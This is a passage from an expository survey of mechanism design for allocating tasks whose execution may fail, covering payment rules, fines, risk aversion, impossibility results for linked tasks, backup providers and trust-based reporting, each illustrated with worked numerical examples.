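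If the buyer refunded the fine only to the winner, every worker would have a reason to win. With £110 added to the winner's payment, worker 1 could claim it was certain to succeed and turn its expected loss of £54 into an expected profit of £56. So the losers must receive a refund too, and its size cannot depend on the recipient's own report. Giving each worker its own W would meet both conditions. Worker 3 would then receive £210 on success and nothing on failure, while workers 1 and 2 would receive £129 each for doing nothing. The refunds would total £368 for a job worth £210. Porter and colleagues consider adding a fixed sum to every worker's payment and reject it for this reason.

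Under the refund scheme, no payment is negative and honesty is still a dominant strategy. So Porter and colleagues' remark that workers with no costs would exaggerate under any rule without negative payments holds only for rules that pay nothing to workers who don't get the job.

Fines can be much smaller if the buyer can check what the worker actually spent. Porter and colleagues propose that the buyer reimburse the winner's cost and add a small share of the difference, which may be negative, between the realised surplus and the best surplus available without that worker. With a 5 per cent share, worker 3 would receive its £60 cost plus £2 if it succeeds, and £60 less £8.50 if it fails. It would never pay the buyer anything, and would still expect to gain 95p. The buyer would keep about £128 on average instead of £110.

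This scheme's weakness is that the incentives shrink along with the fines. Worker 1 would now lose only £2.70 on average by claiming to be certain. A worker who wastes a pound on the job loses 5p and the buyer loses the other 95p, so the scheme suits jobs where the buyer can see both what the worker spent and that the job required it.

*Contingent Payment Mechanisms for Resource Utilization* (2016) limits the penalty directly, in a market where people reserve a resource and may then fail to use it. The seller sets a maximum penalty. Bidders unwilling to accept that penalty bid the highest one they would accept, and bidders willing to accept it bid an additional sum to pay in advance. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy under any maximum, but the result depends on the maximum chosen. If it is zero, the rule becomes a second-price auction with no charge for leaving the resource unused.

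*Mechanism Design for Scheduling with Uncertain Execution Time* (Conitzer and Vidali, 2014) removes fines for a different kind of job. Several machines could run a computation, and each machine's private information is only how likely it is to finish after any given amount of running time. The buyer can switch machines at any point. Every machine costs 1 per hour to run, and the buyer wants to finish at the lowest expected cost. The machine that finishes receives the expected cost of the additional time the others would have needed, and the rest receive nothing.

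Suppose one machine has a one in two chance of finishing in each hour it runs, and another has a one in four chance. The buyer uses the faster machine, which takes two hours on average. The buyer pays it 4 when it finishes, because the slower machine would have needed another four hours on average. The faster machine's expected profit is therefore 2. It loses money if it runs for six hours, but it never has to pay the buyer.

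Payment on success is enough here because the buyer keeps going until the job is done and every hour costs the same, so the best machine is the one with the lowest cost per success.

However, the guarantee is weaker, since honesty is an ex post equilibrium but no longer a dominant strategy. Conitzer and Vidali give an example with three machines whose chances of finishing in the first hour are 40, 30 and 20 per cent. If the second machine falsely claims 50 per cent, it runs first. The first machine then does better to claim 60 per cent than to report its true 40 per cent, because the exaggeration restores the right order and the first machine's profit rises with every hour the buyer saves.

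### Workers who dislike risk or have no money to lose

Porter and colleagues assume that workers are risk-neutral and leave other workers to future research. The assumption matters a good deal in the example. Worker 3 expects to gain £36 from its successes (0.9 × £40) and lose £17 from its failures (0.1 × £170), so it would turn the job down if it gave losses a little more than twice the weight of gains.

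Worker 2 would then get the job, with W equal to worker 1's £75. The expected surplus would fall from £129 to £110, and the buyer would get £75 instead of £110. Worker 2 never fails and so bears no risk. SingleTask therefore favours reliable workers over slightly less reliable ones with a higher surplus once workers are risk-averse.

Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2016), in *Fault Tolerant Mechanism Design for General Task Allocation*, prove that the assumption is necessary. They study payments like those of Porter and colleagues for any number of participants with any preferences over who does what. Honesty is an ex post equilibrium in every case if each participant's valuation is linear in each worker's chance of success, so that a 50 per cent chance is valued exactly halfway between certain failure and certain success. If a valuation lacks this property, somebody gains by lying for some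 types of the other participants.

The condition applies to the buyer's valuation too. Suppose a buyer is so averse to failure that a chance p of success is worth only p²V. If worker 3's chance were 85 per cent, its surplus by this measure would be about £92, and worker 2 would get the job with a surplus of £110. But if worker 3 claimed to be certain of success, it would win, and under the usual payments it would expect a profit of 0.85 × £210 − £60 − £110 = £8.50. The lie is profitable because the worker's expected payment still depends on pV, while the buyer chooses by p²V. Zhao and colleagues add that a valuation of this kind need not give any particular group of participants a reason to lie. In their example with a squared probability, nobody gains by lying.

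A worker may also have too little money to pay the fine. Worker 3 needs £60 for the work and another £110 for the fine if it fails. If the buyer cannot collect the fine, a worker who gets the job expects p(V − W) − c, so its dominant strategy is to report a surplus of V − c/p. These reports rank workers by cost per success, so worker 1 wins and receives £66.67 if it succeeds, as in the auction that paid only on success. Without its fines, SingleTask therefore does no better than a rule under which workers never report their ability.

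Demanding the £110 as a deposit would restore the incentives but would shut out workers who don't have it. A worker has limited liability when the buyer cannot make the worker pay. *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard* (Gottlieb and Moreira, 2022) studies a buyer facing risk-neutral workers with limited liability, who alone know their costs of effort and chances of good results. When the work can only succeed or fail, a menu designed so that workers of different ability choose different contracts would earn the buyer no more than the best single contract.

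### Workers who misjudge their own ability

Honest workers report what they believe, which may be wrong. If worker 3 thinks its chance of success is 95 per cent when it is really 90, it reports a surplus of £139.50, gets the job on the same terms as before and earns £19 on average instead of the £29.50 it expected. The mistake harms no one else. If worker 1 sincerely believes it cannot fail, it takes the job from worker 3 and loses £54 on average, just as if it had lied.

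The buyer does not lose from that mistake, because its income is the second-highest reported surplus, which rises from worker 2's £110 to worker 3's £129. Worker 1 bears a loss, and worker 3 misses a profit of £19. Overconfident workers are also more likely to win than accurate ones with the same ability, so when many workers compete and are unsure of their chances of success, the winner will often have overestimated its own. A cautious worker who suspected this would report a chance below its best guess. Zhao and colleagues extend their results to workers whose chance of success is best judged by pooling several people's opinions, which requires those people to report honestly too.

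### Workers who fail on purpose

So far every worker who accepts the job has attempted it, but a worker could instead skip the attempt, save its cost and report a failure. Under SingleTask, a worker who reported honestly never gains by doing this. Attempting the job earns pV − c − W on average and skipping it earns −W, so attempting is better whenever pV is above c, which is true of every honest worker who gets the job. Worker 3 would pay a £110 fine for doing nothing, but would make an expected profit of £19 by trying.

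Porter and colleagues argue more generally that the payments align a worker's interest with the total surplus. If skipping a job increased the total surplus, the buyer would not have given it to anyone. The same argument applies to how hard a worker tries. Suppose worker 3 could spend £40 on a quick repair with a 70 per cent chance of success, or £90 on a careful one with a 95 per cent chance. These would produce surpluses of £107 and £109.50. Worker 3 keeps whatever surplus it produces above £110, so it does best to spend £60.

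Payments that depend only on reports have the opposite effect. Conitzer and Vidali show this for machines when the VCG formula sets their payments in advance.

Porter and colleagues leave open what happens when workers act against their own interests. A worker who doesn't mind losing money could claim certain success at no cost and win every job. The buyer would still collect W after each failure, if the worker could pay, but better workers would lose the work. Porter and colleagues also limit their claim about deliberate failure to jobs that stand alone. When a worker has a second job that can start only after the first succeeds, failing the first also spares the worker the cost of the second, and the researchers do not know how to extend the result to that case.

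## Several tasks that depend on one another

To illustrate tasks that a buyer cannot treat one at a time, Porter and colleagues describe a parcel that must cross several links owned by different carriers. Each carrier privately knows what its link costs to run and how likely it is to lose the parcel. The buyer gains V if the parcel reaches its destination and nothing otherwise. If an early carrier loses the parcel, the later ones have nothing to carry and so bear no cost.

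MultipleTask, the rule for separate projects, relied on two conditions that fail here. The buyer's value is now all-or-nothing instead of a sum of values for each task, and a carrier's cost depends on the true reliability of the carriers before it. The all-or-nothing value is a problem even if no carrier ever loses a parcel.

### A delivery that needs two carriers

Suppose a delivery is worth £3 to the buyer and has to cross two links. Only carrier A can serve the first link and only carrier B the second. Neither ever fails, and each privately knows whether its cost is £0 or £2. The buyer would like a rule under which honesty is a dominant strategy, the allocation is efficient, honest carriers don't lose money by taking part, and the buyer doesn't lose money either. Porter and colleagues prove that no rule has all four properties.

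1. Suppose A's cost is £2 and B's is £0. The delivery produces a surplus of £1, so an efficient rule goes ahead with it. A won't take part for less than £2, so the buyer has to pay A at least that much.
2. Now suppose both costs are £0. If A claims a cost of £2, the buyer sees the same reports as in step 1 and pays A at least £2, all of it profit. Honesty can be A's best choice only if the buyer also pays A at least £2 for reporting £0.
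3. The same argument applies to B. So when both costs are £0, the buyer pays at least £4 for a delivery worth £3.

Making payments depend on the outcome doesn't help, because the outcome is always a success. Adding carriers or tasks doesn't help either, because the extra carriers might be useless and the extra tasks worthless.

MultipleTask keeps the other three properties but does not protect the buyer against loss. Delivery requires both A and B, so the buyer credits each with the whole £3. It pays out £6 and loses £3.

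The buyer can avoid a loss by giving up some efficiency instead. It could offer each carrier £1.50 and go ahead only if both accept. The delivery happens when both costs are £0, but not when only one of them is £2, even though delivering would still produce a surplus of £1. Offering A £2 and B £1 would allow the delivery when only A's cost is high, but not when only B's is.

When a buyer maximizes profit rather than surplus, there may be no best rule for several tasks, even if the tasks don't depend on one another. Bollini and colleagues give an example with two workers and two separate tasks, where the buyer can always earn slightly more by making certain assignments rarer and raising the payment for success in them.

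### Costs that depend on another carrier's ability

Porter and colleagues prove a similar result for tasks whose values add up, if one task can start only after another succeeds. Suppose the second link is worth £5 to the buyer and the first is worth nothing in itself. Carrier A never fails, and its costs are £2 for the first link and £1 for the second. Carrier B claims it can serve the first link without fail for £1, but it always loses the parcel.

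If A is honest, the efficient choice based on the reports is to give B the first link and A the second. B loses the parcel, so A never starts. Let z be what the buyer pays A in that case.

If the buyer is never to lose money on honest reports, z cannot be positive. If A could not serve the second link, an honest report would rule out any delivery, so the buyer would hire nobody and have nothing to pay A with. It couldn't raise the money by charging B, because B might be honest and would then lose by taking part. If z were positive, A would therefore claim to be capable and collect z, and B's failure would hide the lie.

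So the capable A earns at most zero by being honest. But it could claim costs of £0 for the first link and £4 for the second. The buyer would then do best to give it both links, for a surplus of £1, because using B on the first link would leave no surplus. The buyer must pay at least £4, since a carrier that really had those costs would accept nothing less. A's true costs are £3, so by keeping an unreliable partner off the route, the lie earns it at least £1.

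In the earlier example, the buyer could restore honesty by accepting a loss, but that is not enough when tasks depend on one another and the buyer's value is also all-or-nothing. Suppose A and B can share a two-link route, B also owns a direct link, and A claims to be perfectly reliable. Under any rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy, B faces terms for each assignment that its own report can't change, and the buyer must give B the assignment it likes best on those terms. Porter and colleagues show that, for some costs, B prefers the shared route if A really is reliable and the direct link if A always loses the parcel. The buyer sees the same reports in both cases, so it cannot give B its preferred assignment in both.

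### Honest reports when the others are honest

After these results, Porter and colleagues settle for the weaker standard of ex post equilibrium. They also change the payment. Under MultipleTask, a worker's payment depended on the other workers' predicted results. Now it depends on their actual results:

payment to worker i = realised surplus of everyone else − best expected surplus without i

The realised surplus of everyone else is the value of the completed tasks minus the costs that the other workers reported for the tasks they attempted.

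If the other workers report honestly, worker i does best by reporting honestly too, for the same reason as under VCG. If another worker lies, the buyer maximises a total based on the false report, and worker i may gain by also lying to correct for it.

Porter and colleagues give a numerical example of a delivery, with amounts read here as pounds. The delivery is worth £20, and each attempt at a link costs £1. One route is a single direct link with a 10 per cent chance of success. The other has two links, each with a 50 per cent chance. Carrier A owns the direct link and the first link of the longer route, and carrier B owns the second link.

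The longer route produces an expected surplus of 0.25 × £20 − £1 − 0.5 × £1 = £3.50. B's expected cost is only 0.5 × £1 because B attempts its link half the time. The direct link produces 0.1 × £20 − £1 = £1, so the buyer chooses the longer route. Without B the best surplus would be £1, and without A it would be zero. The payments are as follows, with a minus sign for money that a carrier pays or the buyer loses.

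| What happens | Chance | A receives | B receives | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel arrives | 25% | £19 | £18 | −£17 |
| B loses it | 25% | −£1 | −£2 | £3 |
| A loses it | 50% | £0 | −£2 | £2 |

A expects a profit of £3.50 after costs, and B expects £2.50. Their combined profit is £6, but the route produces only £3.50, so the buyer loses £2.50 on average. Half the time, B also pays £2 for a parcel that never reached it.

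Now suppose A always loses parcels on its first link but reports a 50 per cent chance of success. If B is honest, it pays £2 every time. B does better by claiming that it cannot carry anything. The buyer then uses the direct link, and B receives £18 if the parcel arrives and pays £2 if it doesn't, which averages zero. So honesty is not a dominant strategy for B.

A loses by this lie as well. It spends £1 on every attempt and receives nothing, while an honest report would have earned it £1 on average from the direct link. So a carrier that knows its own ability and cares only about money will not tell the lie, but one that sincerely overrates itself would make the same report. When an overconfident worker wins a single job under SingleTask, it bears the loss itself, but here B loses too.

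Ex post equilibrium has become a common standard for such cases. *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence* (2026), which covers allocating chores whose cost to one person depends on what others know, defines a truthful mechanism as one where truthful reporting is an ex post equilibrium. Under this standard, workers don't need to guess how likely the others' types are, but they do need to trust the others' reports.

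### Reimbursing costs that the buyer can check

The buyer's losses and the carriers' large fines both disappear if the buyer can see, before it pays, what each worker actually spent. Porter and colleagues adapt a design by Nisan and Ronen in which the buyer pays

payment to worker i = i's actual cost + a fixed share of the realised total surplus

The buyer sets the share in advance and can make it as small as they like. The single-job version in the previous section also subtracts the best surplus available without the worker.

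The buyer refunds each worker's cost, so the worker's profit is the bonus alone. The bonus is a fixed share of the total surplus. When the other workers are honest, a worker therefore maximises its bonus by reporting honestly, because an honest report helps the buyer find the best allocation.

If each carrier on the £20 route has a 5 per cent share, each receives a bonus of 90p if the parcel arrives, pays 10p if B loses it and pays 5p if A loses it. The bonus averages 17.5p per carrier, so the buyer keeps £3.15 of the £3.50 surplus instead of losing £2.50. In general the buyer keeps all of the surplus except the carriers' combined share.

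The scheme also works for the £3 delivery when neither carrier has any costs. Each carrier receives 15p and the buyer keeps £2.70. The impossibility proof no longer applies because a carrier with no costs can't collect £2 by claiming to have spent it.

Honesty is still only an ex post equilibrium. If A always loses parcels on its first link and claims otherwise, an honest B loses 5p each time, and it could gain 5p on average by claiming to be useless, so that the buyer uses the direct link. A now loses only 10p by lying, so a carrier has little reason to be careful about its estimate. The buyer must also be able to audit costs, which is easier for a hired van than for one parcel in the hold of a scheduled flight.

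### Which buyers and workers the payment suits

A two-link route succeeds with probability p₁ × p₂, which is not a sum of the two carriers' chances. Zhao and colleagues, whose risk-neutrality condition appeared in the previous section, show that payment after the event can handle such products. They require each participant's valuation v to satisfy the following for every worker, with the other workers' chances held fixed:

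v(p) = p × v(1) + (1 − p) × v(0)

Here p is the worker's chance of success, v(1) is the value if the worker is certain to succeed, and v(0) is the value if the worker is certain to fail. A valuation of £20 × p₁ × p₂ passes the test because it rises in a straight line with p₁ when p₂ is fixed, and with p₂ when p₁ is fixed. Mathematicians call such a function multilinear.

The buyer chooses based on the left side, while payments that depend on actual results equal the right side on average. The two sides differed for the buyer in the previous section who valued a chance p at p²V.

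If the two sides differ for some allocation, Zhao and colleagues construct a case in which a worker lies. They adjust that worker's valuation until this allocation and another are almost tied in the buyer's calculation. The worker's profit includes the gap between the two sides, so it is clearly higher under one of the two allocations. If the buyer is about to choose the other, the worker can change the choice with a small false report.

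Honest participants may still lose by taking part if they care about what others do. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, three people are going to a party. Bob and Tom each have a car, and Alice would otherwise pay 20 for a taxi. The detour to drive Alice would cost Bob 3 and Tom 2. Bob and Tom both like Alice's company, and Bob doesn't want her to travel with Tom.

Suppose Alice's company is worth 1 to Bob and 2 to Tom, and Bob would pay 3 to keep them apart. The total value is 18 if Bob drives Alice and 17 if Tom does, so Bob should drive. The others' total is 20 in either case, so Bob adds nothing to it and receives no payment. He is left with 1 − 3 = −2. Zhao and colleagues prove that honest participants avoid expected losses if and only if nobody dislikes an arrangement in which they themselves have no task. Ordinary carriers meet this condition, because a carrier with no task has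 no cost.

A necessary condition from Jehiel and Moldovanu applies when nobody can check whether the tasks succeeded. Suppose a worker gains £1 from its own success in one assignment and £2 from its own success in another, and the efficient choice between them depends on the other workers' types. An efficient rule can be truthful only if everyone together also gains exactly twice as much from the second success, which would normally happen only by coincidence. Even then, the condition doesn't guarantee that a truthful rule exists, and it covers only independent tasks.

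Zhao and colleagues leave the problem open for workers or buyers who dislike risk. They give the example of a passenger who won't accept an unreliable driver for an important trip.

### Hiring several providers for the same job

A backup provider has work only if the earlier providers fail, unlike a later carrier on a delivery route, who has work only if the earlier carriers succeed. *Algorithms and mechanisms for procuring services with uncertain durations using redundancy* (Stein, Gerding and colleagues, 2011) studies a buyer who needs a computation finished by a deadline and can hire several providers for it, all at once or one after another. Each provider privately knows its cost and how likely it is to finish within any given time. The buyer cannot stop a provider once it has started.

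In one example, a graphic designer needs an image within 60 minutes and values it at $100. An office computer costs $0.60 to use and takes two hours on average, so it has about a 39 per cent chance of finishing in time. A mainframe costs $60 and takes a minute and a half on average. The expected surplus is $38.75 from one office computer and $40 from the mainframe.

The best plan is to start three office computers immediately and call the mainframe after 54.5 minutes if none of them has finished. The designer needs the mainframe only about a quarter of the time, and the image is almost certain to be ready. The expected surplus rises to $82.27.

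This calculation assumes that the computers' delays are unrelated. If all the uncertainty comes from the difficulty of the image, three identical computers would finish at the same moment, so the designer should use only one. The best plan is then to start one office computer and call the mainframe after 52 minutes, which gives a surplus of $60.02.

Stein and colleagues simulated many such markets, giving providers random costs and speeds. When delays were independent, the best plan produced over 40 per cent more surplus on average than hiring the best single provider. The largest gain came with 50 providers, a valuable job and a short deadline, where the best plan's surplus was 83 per cent of the job's value, compared with 36 per cent for the best single provider.

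Backups added nothing in the same markets when delays were perfectly correlated, because a provider that starts late has to catch up with the one already running. Backups helped when the deadline was long, faster providers cost more, and jobs were either easy or very hard. The gain then averaged 24 per cent and reached 27 per cent in some markets.

### Payments for main providers and backups

These gains assume that the buyer already knows every provider's cost and speed. If it has to ask, the VCG formula again rewards providers for overstating their chances of finishing on time. Stein and colleagues fix this with the same kind of payment that Porter and colleagues use for linked tasks. If the job finishes on time, each provider in the plan receives the job's value, minus the costs of the other providers that the buyer started, minus the best expected surplus without this provider. If the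 job is late, the payment leaves out the job's value. Providers outside the plan receive nothing.

The timing of the payment matters for backups. Suppose a job is worth $10 and two providers each have a cost of $5. One has a 90 per cent chance of success and goes first, and the other has an 80 per cent chance and waits as a backup.

If the buyer knew these chances and asked only about costs, it could use VCG and pay the backup $0.80 in advance, which would cover the backup's average cost of $0.50. But a backup that was called on would lose $4.20 by doing the work, so it would rather return the $0.80 and refuse.

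Under the scheme that pays after the outcome is known, the backup earns $1 whenever the first provider succeeds. If the first provider fails, the backup expects to lose $6 by trying and would lose $9 by refusing, so it tries. Its average profit is $0.30 under both schemes. But the buyer must be able to collect the $9, and the backup still loses money whenever it has to work.

Honesty is again only an ex post equilibrium. If the first provider can never finish but claims a 90 per cent chance, an honest backup expects to lose $6, and it would do better to claim a cost of $10 so that the buyer leaves it out.

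Stein and colleagues also tested simpler rules for buyers who already know how fast each provider is and need to learn only its cost. In the uniform-price rule, the buyer announces a number k, considers only the k providers with the lowest reported costs, and pays each one it starts the (k+1)th-lowest reported cost. In the pairing rule, the buyer pairs providers at random, keeps the one with the lower reported cost in each pair, and pays it the other's reported cost if the buyer starts it. The percentages below compare each rule with the surplus available to a buyer who knew everything.

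| Rule | Private information | Honesty | Total surplus | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment after the outcome | Cost and speed | Ex post equilibrium | 100% | 86% |
| Uniform price, best k | Cost | Dominant strategy | 94% | 86% |
| Pairing | Cost | Dominant strategy | 87% | 77% |

Under the two simpler rules, no provider ever loses money, even after bad luck. However, the buyer screens by cost alone and may exclude a fast, expensive provider that it needs. The uniform-price rule also depends on a good choice of k, and in some simulations a bad choice cut the buyer's gain to as low as 25 per cent. Payment after the outcome does worst for the buyer when there are few providers, because each one is hard to replace and receives a high payment, like the two carriers on the £3 delivery.

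All the efficient rules for linked tasks and backups also require the buyer to find the best allocation exactly. Twelve providers can be started in 1.3 billion possible orders. Stein and colleagues' search method finds the best plan for 12 in about two seconds, but it becomes too slow with many more. The buyer can't simply use a quick approximation, because a provider might then gain from a false report that steers the approximation in its favour.

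Stein and colleagues get round this by limiting the number of providers in a plan before anyone reports, then choosing the best plan within that limit. Honesty remains an ex post equilibrium because no report can change the limit. In most of their simulations with 50 providers, a limit of two or three achieved nearly the full surplus, though urgent, valuable jobs needed a limit of four to exceed 90 per cent of it. These results aren't guaranteed in general, because if providers cost nothing and each is very unlikely to finish, the best plan starts all of them, and a plan limited to four could achieve only a tiny fraction of the best plan's surplus.

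## Using other people's reports about a worker's reliability

In the settings so far, each worker reports only its own cost and chance of success. But other people may also know a good deal about a worker. In the film studio example from Ramchurn and colleagues, the data centres have subcontracted work to one another, and the studio has hired some of them before. Their opinions matter because a centre such as PoorRender Ltd may honestly rate its images more highly than the studio does.

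### Turning many reports into one probability

Each participant reports its own cost and, for every data centre including itself, the chance that the centre would do the job properly. The studio then combines the reports on each centre with a formula called a trust function. The usual choice is a weighted average:

chance of success = w₁ × report 1 + w₂ × report 2 + …

The weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1. A customer who has seen a centre do fifty jobs deserves more weight than one who has seen ten, and the studio may also give more weight to customers whose standards resemble its own. Ramchurn and colleagues take the weights as given, though they accept that a buyer may have to learn them over many jobs.

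Earlier trust models combined reports in similar ways without giving anyone a reason to be honest. Peer prediction, a scheme from 2005, gives people a reason by paying them according to how well their reports match other people's. Ramchurn and colleagues object that it ignores how the buyer will use the reports, although an error about a bridge builder is more serious than one about a car mechanic. A competitor may also gain more from winning the contract than it loses by giving a poor review.

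### Running down a competitor

Ramchurn and colleagues give an example with two data centres that have no costs. A studio values a job at £100 and gives both centres' reports equal weight.

| | Chance that centre 1 succeeds | Chance that centre 2 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Centre 1's evidence | 60% | 100% |
| Centre 2's evidence | 80% | 60% |
| Average | 70% | 80% |

Centre 2 should get the job, which gives an expected surplus of £80. Suppose the studio uses SingleTask and leaves out the winner's own reports when it calculates W, the best surplus available without the winner.

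If both centres are honest, centre 2 wins and centre 1 earns nothing. But centre 1 can report that centre 2 has no chance of success. Centre 2's average then falls to 30 per cent, and centre 1 wins with 70 per cent. W leaves out centre 1's reports, so the only evidence on centre 2 is its own figure of 60 per cent, and W is £60. Centre 1 then expects a profit of £70 − £60 = £10, and the expected surplus falls from £80 to £70.

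When workers reported only on themselves, W was the surplus that the buyer gave up by not hiring the next best worker. Here the buyer gives up £80 but charges centre 1 only £60, because centre 1 holds the evidence for the other £20. Counting centre 1's report would be worse, because W would fall to £30 and centre 1 would expect a profit of £40 from the same lie.

### Paying every reporter for the result

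The trust-based mechanism of Ramchurn and colleagues pays the losers as well as the winner. C is the winner's reported cost, and B is an amount that the studio calculates for each participant from the others' reports.

| | Job succeeds | Job fails |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the winner | V − B | −B |
| Payment to each loser | V − C − B | −C − B |

The winner bears its own cost, and each loser has the winner's cost deducted from its payment. So every participant expects the same profit, apart from B:

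pV − C − B

Here p is the chance that the winner succeeds. A participant's own report does not appear in this formula. V depends on the result, C comes from the winner, and B comes from the other participants. A winner that misstates its cost still bears its true cost. A report can therefore change a participant's profit only by changing who gets the job.

The studio gives the job to the centre with the highest reported pV − C, which is also the choice that pays each participant most if its own report is true. In the example, centre 1 expects £80 − B if centre 2 does the job and £70 − B if centre 1 does it, so centre 1 now expects to lose £10 if it wins the job by understating centre 2's reliability.

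Ramchurn and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy here, but only for participants who believe everyone else's reports. Suppose centre 1's evidence puts centre 2 at 70 per cent instead of 100. Centre 2's true average is then 65 per cent, and centre 1 should win with 70. If centre 2 claims to be certain of success, its average rises to 85 per cent and it wins. If centre 1 realises the claim is false, it can gain £5 by rating centre 2 at 30 per cent, which restores the right choice. Ramchurn and colleagues' earlier version claims only that honesty is best when the others are honest. *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018) explains why auctions of this kind can rarely offer a stronger guarantee: one bidder's false report can lead the auctioneer to overcharge another.

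Honesty also depends on reporters accepting the weights given to their evidence. A customer who thinks the studio gives their evidence too little weight can exaggerate to compensate.

Published accounts differ on which trust functions the mechanism allows. Ramchurn and colleagues say that any will do. Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2015), in *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty*, state that honesty is always an ex post equilibrium only if the trust function is multilinear, as an average or a product is, but they only sketch a proof. For a single job, the argument above works for any function that turns honest reports into the real chance of success. The function's shape matters, though, when reporters are unsure of their own evidence. Someone who thinks a centre's reliability is equally likely to be 50 or 90 per cent can safely report 70 if the function averages the reports,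 but 70 would be too low if it squared each one.

### What the studio pays for honest reports

The reports can cost the studio more than the job is worth. If B were zero, the studio would pay each centre £100 on success, or £200 in total for a job worth £100. Ramchurn and colleagues therefore set B as high as they can without giving any honest participant an expected loss. For each participant, B is the largest surplus available if that participant did no work and had reported the least favourable evidence possible.

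In the example, the worst report either centre could make about the other is a zero chance of success, which would leave the other with an average of 30 per cent. B is therefore £30 for both. Each centre receives £70 if the job succeeds and pays £30 if it fails, which averages £50. On average, the studio pays £100 for work worth £80.

The studio pays less if everyone knows that no centre is very unreliable. If every report must be at least 60 per cent, the studio could set B at £60 and pay the two centres £40 in total on average. It could also charge £60 without this minimum and accept that some participants would stay away. Each reporter also costs less when there are many of them. With ten equally weighted reporters, one report can move the average by at most ten percentage points, so a loser's payment averages at most £10.

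Some participants may still dislike the terms, because a centre that did no work pays a fine when another centre fails. The studio also has more reason to lie about the result than under SingleTask. If it keeps good images and calls them a failure, it saves £100 on each of the two centres. Ramchurn and colleagues reply that the studio wants its chosen centre to stay in business for the next job. That gives little protection against lying if the studio doesn't expect to hire again.

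### Why one round of reports usually fails

The studio avoids a problem that makes most rules of this kind fail. *Auction Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2003) illustrates the problem with two firms that could drill for oil on the same land. Only firm 1 knows the quantity of oil, q, and its own fixed cost, c. The land is worth 2q − c to firm 1 and q to firm 2, so firm 1 should have it when q is above c. Here are two cases that fit the model, in millions of pounds.

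| | q | c | Worth to firm 1 | Worth to firm 2 | Who should drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 18 | 19 | 17 | 18 | Firm 2 |
| Case B | 12 | 11 | 13 | 12 | Firm 1 |

Firm 1 should get the land when it is worth £13 million to the firm (case B), but not when it is worth £17 million (case A). To make firm 1 give up the land in case A, the seller must pay it at least £17 million more for reporting A than for reporting B. But then firm 1 would report A in case B too, giving up land worth £13 million for at least £17 million. Payments based on firm 1's report alone cannot avoid this.

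If c were public, the seller could charge firm 1 a price of c. Firm 1 would accept when 2q − c > c, that is, when q > c. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that efficient rules can exist in such cases, where each participant has one piece of private information that affects their own value strongly enough compared with its effect on other people's values.

When a participant has several pieces of information, their expected profit from reporting honestly can change with each piece. Under a truthful rule, the rate of change for each piece depends on how likely the participant is to get the outcome that the information concerns, and on how much the information matters to them. These rates must be consistent with each other, because the total change in profit must be the same whichever piece changes first. An efficient rule sets the chances of each outcome according to everyone's values, and the rates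 are then consistent only in special cases.

The data centres have the kind of information that causes the trouble, because centre 1's evidence about centre 2 affects which choice is right but not centre 1's costs. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Nath, Zoeter and colleagues, 2015) cites a still stronger result from 2006. If honesty has to be an ex post equilibrium, then in general the only non-random rules that work are those that choose the same outcome whatever people report.

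### Asking again after the decision

Mezzetti's delayed payments avoid the impossibility result because participants report twice. They report their private information before the seller makes the efficient choice, and afterwards they report how much that choice was worth to them. Each participant then receives the sum of the values the others reported in the second round, minus a charge that its own reports cannot affect.

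For the oil land, only firm 2 needs to report in the second round. If firm 2 gets the land, it drills and reports its profit, q, and firm 1 receives that amount. In case A, firm 1 gets £18 million if it is honest and £17 million if it claims case B. In case B, it gets £13 million if it is honest and £12 million if it claims case A. Firm 2 pays the value of q that firm 1 reported in the first round, so the seller breaks even when both firms are honest.

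The method relies on firm 2 reporting its profit truthfully, but firm 2's payment does not depend on that report. Firm 2 therefore has no incentive to report truthfully or to lie, and a small bribe or a grudge could change its answer. In another of Mezzetti's designs, a losing bidder pays a large fine if the winner's reported value contradicts the loser's earlier report, so a winner who reports carelessly could ruin an honest loser.

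Nath and colleagues give participants a strict reason to be honest in the second round too. Their mechanism is for repeatedly choosing who joins a team, such as one made up of hospitals and the outside experts who read their scans, when those left out gain nothing. *An Assignment Problem with Interdependent Valuations and Externalities* (2023) puts the extra stage before the decision. Buyers receive rewards designed to make them report their information honestly, and the mechanism publishes the probabilities that follow from the reports. An ordinary VCG mechanism can then choose the assignment and set the payments.

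The studio needs only one round of reports because it can use the finished images instead of a second. The rival's evidence matters only because it helps predict whether the job will succeed, and everyone can see whether it did. The centres' other private information is their costs, which affect only themselves. So the studio can calculate what the decision was worth to everyone else without asking again. Ramchurn and colleagues rely on this when they make payments depend on completion, but the method fails if the studio and the centres cannot agree on whether the images were good enough.

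### Finding the best allocation

With one job, the studio only has to compare a few centres. Ramchurn and colleagues also cover many customers who want sets of tasks from many centres. The calculation is then hard because, with trust, the value of a set of tasks depends on which centre does each one, whereas customers in an ordinary exchange don't care. If 20 customers each want the same five tasks and any of 15 centres could do each task, there are 20 × 15⁵, or about 15 million, combinations of a customer and an assignment of centres to tasks to consider.

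They prove that the problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method for solving it that stays fast as the problem grows. Finding an allocation that is guaranteed to be close to the best is also hard. They used commercial optimisation software to solve simulated cases in which most customers and centres bid on only some sets of tasks. The times below are the worst cases for 20 customers and 15 centres.

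| Number of tasks | Longest solving time |
|---|---|
| 5 | 34 seconds |
| 8 | 40 minutes |
| 10 | 3 days |

Adding three tasks multiplied the time by about 70, and adding another two multiplied it by more than 100. Adding customers or centres had less effect. Computers have become faster since 2009, but at this rate a machine 100 times as fast would handle only about two more tasks in the same time. The buyer also has to solve similar problems to work out each participant's payment.

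### Paying people to bring in better workers

A buyer can only hire workers they have heard of. *Task Allocation on Networks with Execution Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2022) studies a buyer who knows a few workers, who in turn know others. A worker who wants the job has no reason to tell a stronger competitor about it.

In their mechanism, each worker reports a cost and the chance of delivering each level of quality, measured here in pounds, and chooses whom to invite. The buyer finds the worker with the highest expected surplus and the chain of people without whom it couldn't have reached that worker. For each person in the chain, let w be the best expected surplus available if that person had never taken part, which also removes anyone the buyer could reach only through them. Then

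payment to a recruiter = the next person's w − the recruiter's own w

payment to the worker who does the job = actual quality − the worker's own w

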